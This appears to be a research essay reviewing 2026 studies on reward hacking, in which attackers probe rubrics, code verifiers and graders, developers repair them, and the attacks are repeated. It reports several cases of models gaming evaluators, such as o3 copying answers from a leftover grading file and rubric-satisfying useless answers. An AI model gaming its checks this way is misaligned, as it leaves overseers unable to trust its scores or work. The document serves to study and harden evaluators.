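1. An attacker searches for answers that score higher than they deserve.
2. The developer repairs the evaluator.
3. The attacker searches again with at least as much effort, knowing what has changed.
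4. Someone who can judge true quality checks the new exploits. They also check that the evaluator still accepts good answers, because an evaluator that rejected everything would resist every attack.

The developer then compares the two searches to see whether exploits have become rarer, harder to find or less harmful. One of these can change without the others. Suppose the attacker fooled the evaluator on 80 of 100 leases before the repair and 78 afterwards, but each success now takes 50 attempts instead of 5 and gives the bad answer a lead of 1 point over an honest answer instead of 4. Someone who counted only the successful attacks would think the repair had failed, even though exploits had become harder to find and less harmful.

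The smaller lead would protect a policy the most in training. A person might give up after 50 attempts, but a training run that draws 100,000 answers would produce the exploit about 2,000 times. With a KL penalty of β = 0.5, ideal training multiplies the ratio of the exploit's probability to an honest answer's by about 3,000 if the exploit leads by 4 points, but by only about 7 if it leads by 1 point.

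### A second attack on repaired rubrics

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked and repaired rubrics (written lists of scoring criteria) in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*. A language model wrote mostly medical questions and a rubric for each. Rubrics like these are easy to exploit. For example, if a criterion gives points to any answer that mentions a complication, an answer can earn them by naming the complication without saying anything useful about it.

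For each question, a model given the rubric wrote an adversarial answer, meant to score as high as possible while being as useless as possible. The same model also wrote an honest answer without the rubric. A rubric counted as exploitable unless the honest answer scored at least 0.20 higher than the adversarial one, where full marks are about 1. Nearly 99% of the original rubrics were exploitable.

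During training, the researchers repaired rubrics by adding criteria that separated a better answer from an exploit. The adversary then attacked again and found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases (84%). Before training began, 2,796 tasks had failed the adversary's attack, and a model rewrote them and their rubrics. After the rewrite, the share of these tasks on which the honest answer outscored the exploit rose from 0.1% to 33%, and the exploit's average lead fell from 0.43 to 0.01.

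After the rewrites, exploits gained the adversary much less, but they were still common. The honest answer had the full 0.20 margin on only 22% of the tasks, so the adversary still won on the other 78%.

The figures for the rewritten tasks probably overstate how much the repair helped. Dai and colleagues adopted a rewrite only if a fresh attack on it had a smaller lead than before, and they used those same attacks to measure the improvement. An attack can go badly by chance, so this is regressional Goodhart. Another attack on the adopted rubrics would probably do somewhat better. The rewrites could also change the question, which makes the two attacks harder to compare.

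Each case got at most two rounds of repair, so the study can't show whether more rounds would have eliminated the exploits. But results on a separate benchmark suggest that the repairs were useful. HealthBench Professional has 525 tasks, which a language model graded using rubrics written by physicians. A 9-billion-parameter model scored 0.533 after training with the adversary's help, 0.506 when the rubrics evolved without an adversary, and 0.424 when they did not evolve. Training on a rubric can therefore improve answers even if a determined adversary can still exploit the rubric.

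The researchers also sorted 12,147 exploits that arose in training on medical, legal, financial and scientific tasks. In a third of them, the answer contained something wrong or unsafe that no criterion penalized. Another 29% depended on loosely worded criteria. General drafting rules can address loose wording, and the researchers' system developed a short set of them, such as never giving points just for naming a topic. Unpenalized errors are harder to prevent in advance, because each question has its own possible errors and a rubric can list only some of them.

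### A hundred rounds of new rules

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, the attacker faced many more rounds of repair and learned from each one. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter language model to get good outcomes under written rules, such as an airline's ticket conditions, while a second language model simulated the results of its plans. After each successful exploit, the system added a rule against it, and later plans that broke this rule earned no reward.

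Although loopholes kept accumulating over the 100 rounds, most of the five runs reached their highest scores early. Later loopholes therefore yielded no higher scores than the early ones, and some yielded much lower scores.

The list of loopholes is long partly because of poor repairs. Many rules blocked only the wording of a plan, as in the environments based on drug patents and credit cards. If fifty rules each block one description of a scheme, the policy can still use a fifty-first. One rule against the scheme itself might have blocked every description.

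The researchers also compared 32 environments that reconstructed real regulations, as they stood before authorities closed known loopholes, with 40 that used invented rules and planted loopholes. The policy's discoveries levelled off much earlier in the planted environments. A developer who tests only on planted exploits could therefore see the policy stop finding new ones and wrongly expect the same in real use.

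The simulated world limits what we can conclude about real institutions. A language model decided what each plan would achieve, and a language model also judged whether two loopholes were the same. People agreed with the loophole judgments on 93 of 100 pairs, so the loophole count is probably not just a result of judging errors.

### Repairs that held

The strongest evidence for repair comes from tasks where an agent uses tools and a program checks the result. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step jobs such as cleaning data and searching logs. In the ordinary version, the task workspace also contained grading scripts and other revealing files, as in some public benchmarks. The hardened version restricted access to these files, protected the grading code, checked the intermediate steps and randomized some of their outputs.

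After hardening, the share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after). In one ordinary run, OpenAI's o3 copied its answers from a leftover grading file. When the hardened version made that file inaccessible, the same model did the work honestly. No single measure accounted for the improvement. Protecting the grader alone cut exploits by 41.5%, and restricting file access alone cut them by 36.9%.

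However, Thaman told the models only to complete their tasks, so the figures measure how often exploits occur in ordinary work, not how well the hardened version withstands a deliberate search for them. No model was trained against the hardened version either, so training could not have made the remaining exploits common.

The count also depends on rules that recognize known types of exploit. A manual check of 50 runs that these rules had passed found no missed exploits, but the rules may miss new types that later models discover. All 13 models used exploits more often on harder versions of the tasks, even though their opportunities to cheat were the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, rose from 0% to 1.8%. Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns unless developers keep improving it as models improve.

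Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, attacked their repairs. They set up a loop in which one AI agent attacked a verifier (the program that scores the answers) and a second agent patched it. On one of their two benchmarks, a third agent checked that honest solutions still passed. On the other, they checked this with a known correct solution. Agents could also share patches between tasks that used similar code.

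The researchers ran the loop with a relatively weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, but let the attacker read the verifier's code. They then tested the patched verifiers with stronger models that could not read the code. Some attacks used exploits that other people had published, and others had no hints.

| Benchmark and attacker | Type of attack | Success before repair | Success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
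| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | No hints | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, Claude Opus 4.7 | No hints | 61% | 0% |
| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Published exploits | 62% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | No hints | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Published exploits | 50% | 39% |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that defences built against a weaker but informed attacker can resist a stronger, uninformed one. This makes sense because a patch closes a fault no matter how the attacker found it. On one KernelBench task, the informed attacker learned from the code how to distort a comparison used in the score, and did so twice. None of 49 attempts by uninformed attackers found the same fault.

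The difference between the two benchmarks probably reflects how much their tasks have in common. KernelBench tasks require fast programs for graphics processors, and all of them used the same verifier in this experiment. Terminal Bench tasks vary much more, so a patch for one is less likely to help another. If all attempts without hints after repair had been equally likely to succeed, at 16.7%, three attempts per task would have produced at least one success on 42% of tasks. The actual figure was 30%, which suggests that the remaining successes were concentrated on tasks that the loop had failed to fix.

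The KernelBench result also needs qualification because the researchers generated the test attacks once and ran the same attacks against every version of the verifier. Fresh attacks by models that know nothing about the verifier might resemble these, but a policy in training gets a score after each attempt and can adapt. When the run ended after 14 rounds, the informed attacker inside the loop was still finding new exploits, even though the test attacks had been failing for several rounds.

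Progress was uneven too. Gemini's attacks without hints succeeded 2% of the time after round 2, 61% after round 5 and 0% after round 8. The researchers measured these rates after relaxing the verifiers, because the loop's final version rejected every honest solution by both test models. Before it was relaxed, the round-5 version blocked all of Gemini's attacks without hints but also rejected all of its honest solutions. The relaxed final version accepted 98% of Gemini's honest solutions and still blocked all the test attacks. On Terminal Bench, the share of honest solutions that passed fell from 76.1% to 65.2%, even though an agent checked honest solutions throughout.

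### When the attacker is too weak

When an attacker stops finding exploits, the evaluator may be sound, or the attacker may have run out of ideas. In one KernelBench variant, the attacker inside the loop could not read the verifier, and the agents did not share patches. The attacker stopped finding exploits after two rounds, so the loop classified the verifier as robust. But Gemini 3.1 Pro still succeeded with 52% of the attacks based on published exploits, and Claude Opus 4.7 did exactly as well as before any repairs.

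A more capable attacker can change the result even if the evaluator stays the same. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) studied 49 programming tasks that use automatic tests to check a proposed bug fix. Claude Sonnet 4 found a fix that passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct one on 22.4% of the tasks. With the same instructions, the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%. Some of these differences may be harmless, but the stronger model's rate was also higher, at 21.8% compared with 8.2%, when Rajan counted only differences on inputs that the bug report described.

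A good repair may look like a failure if a developer attacks the original evaluator with one model and the repaired evaluator with a newer one. The fairest comparison uses the same attackers on both versions and includes at least one stronger than the attacker used to design the repair.

That stronger attacker should also know about the repair. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 18.3% of attacks without hints after two rounds of repair, but in 63.1% of trials when it could read the fully repaired verifier. The claim that repairs against a weak attacker also protect against a strong one is therefore much more convincing when the strong attacker has to guess how the evaluator works. A policy in ordinary training is between these two cases, because it cannot read the reward model's code but is updated using millions of its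 scores.

Training can also give an attacker abilities that instructions alone do not. In the experiment on social rules, a model with fixed weights was shown the growing list of rules and searched for ways around them. It rediscovered 43% of the loopholes that real authorities had closed, while a model trained on its own results rediscovered 61%. A developer who only prompts a model to attack the repaired evaluator may therefore miss exploits that the next training run would find.

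Even a strong attacker may search in the wrong places. Rajan had an AI agent attack the graders of 61 scientific benchmark tasks for up to an hour each, and it never succeeded. Rajan then took correct results for 40 of these tasks and spoiled them in known ways, for example by adding noise or changing their scale. Five graders accepted results that were clearly wrong. Training might never produce those results, but they show that a failed attack doesn't prove a grader is sound.

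### When a judge certifies the repair

Rajan's audit also shows why someone has to check each repair against the exploit it was meant to stop. For eight programming tasks with confirmed exploits, one language model wrote new tests to catch the exploits, and another judged whether the tests would work. The judge reported that seven tasks were repaired, but when Rajan ran the tests, only one was.

Across four versions of this repair process, Rajan could confirm or refute 61 of the judge's favourable verdicts by running the code. Thirty were wrong. In 14 of these, the new test rejected the correct fix, and in the other 16 it accepted both the correct fix and the exploit. An earlier version of the paper had relied on such verdicts when it reported that nine of eleven tasks were repaired. Running the tests also revealed two mistakes in Rajan's software, one of which had made some repairs target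 the wrong exploits.

Models can write useful repairs if a program checks them properly. In training data for a coding agent, Rajan found 324 wrong fixes that the original tests had rewarded, and the improved process produced a working test for 290 of them. A test counted as working if it accepted the correct fix and rejected one particular wrong fix. A second attack would be needed to show whether it also rejects related wrong fixes.

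Mistakes about true quality can also inflate the number of faults found. When Rajan asked an attacker for wrong fixes without showing it the correct one, 28 of the 91 fixes that passed the tests were actually correct. A developer who counted every successful attack as an exploit would have overestimated the number of faults by more than 40%. Repeated over several rounds, this mistake could make new faults seem to keep appearing in a closed pool.

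Given these problems, the bounded-defect view is well supported only if attacks succeed less often and gain less after each repair, even when the attackers are stronger, have read the repaired evaluator and have trained against it. The evaluator must also still accept good answers. Repeated success by new attackers would support the adaptive-failure view, especially if their exploits had new causes and gained as much as the old ones. If attackers kept finding variants of one trick that each gained a little, that would be weaker support, because a better repair might stop them all.

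### From automated evaluators to people

All these experiments attacked programs, rubrics or language models. None tested whether human raters became harder to fool after a repair, so the percentages are weak evidence about people.

Once a developer adds a check to a program, the program applies it to every answer. Human raters are less consistent, and one who learns to verify clause numbers on Monday may forget on a busy Friday. She also has limited time. The repaired KernelBench verifier had six layers of defence. If a rater needed a minute for each of six checks, she couldn't finish them in the four minutes she has for the tenant's lease answer.

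But people, unlike a rubric, can reject an answer that satisfies every instruction and plainly misses the point. Rewording a plan to suit the latest rule might not work on a rater who understands what the rule is for.

Developers can give raters more time, better tools or more training. Extra time helps if the evidence is available and raters have been too rushed to examine it. But repeating the attack may produce longer answers that use up that time.

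The findings about programs apply most directly to tools. For example, a tool could display each cited clause beside the claim it is meant to support every time, however tired the rater is. But the tool could also have faults. An answer might quote a clause accurately but omit the exception in the next one, and the rater might trust the answer more because the quotation matched. The developer should therefore attack the rater and the tool together.

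Training raters is closest to adding rules to a rubric. Teaching them to check what each source says would protect them against irrelevant court cases, while a warning about clause numbers would not. The experiment on social rules makes it plausible that the broader lesson would also last longer, though none of these studies tested this on people.

Training raters cannot fix some faults, because the evaluator cannot see the relevant fact. Zhong and colleagues describe a task that asks an agent to erase a file so thoroughly that nobody can recover it. Inside the test environment, this looks the same as ordinary deletion, so no patch would let the verifier distinguish the two. Raters who never see the lease have the same problem with the tenant's question. The earlier shopping experiment suggests giving raters the missing fact, since they judged the assistant much more accurately once they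 knew whether the product met their needs.

A repeated-attack test with people could use two groups of raters, one under the old conditions and the other with the new tool or training. Both groups would judge a mix of new attacks and correct answers about leases they had not seen. A lawyer would decide which answers were wrong and how much harm each could do. The correct answers are necessary because training might simply make raters suspicious of everything.

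Rating time would limit the search. If each judgement takes ten minutes, 1,000 attempts need about 167 hours. The developer could use a language model to imitate the raters, attack that model thousands of times and show people only the most successful answers. This would find exploits that work on both the model and the raters, but it would miss any that work only on people. Even if the raters rejected every answer they saw, a search aimed directly at them might still have succeeded.
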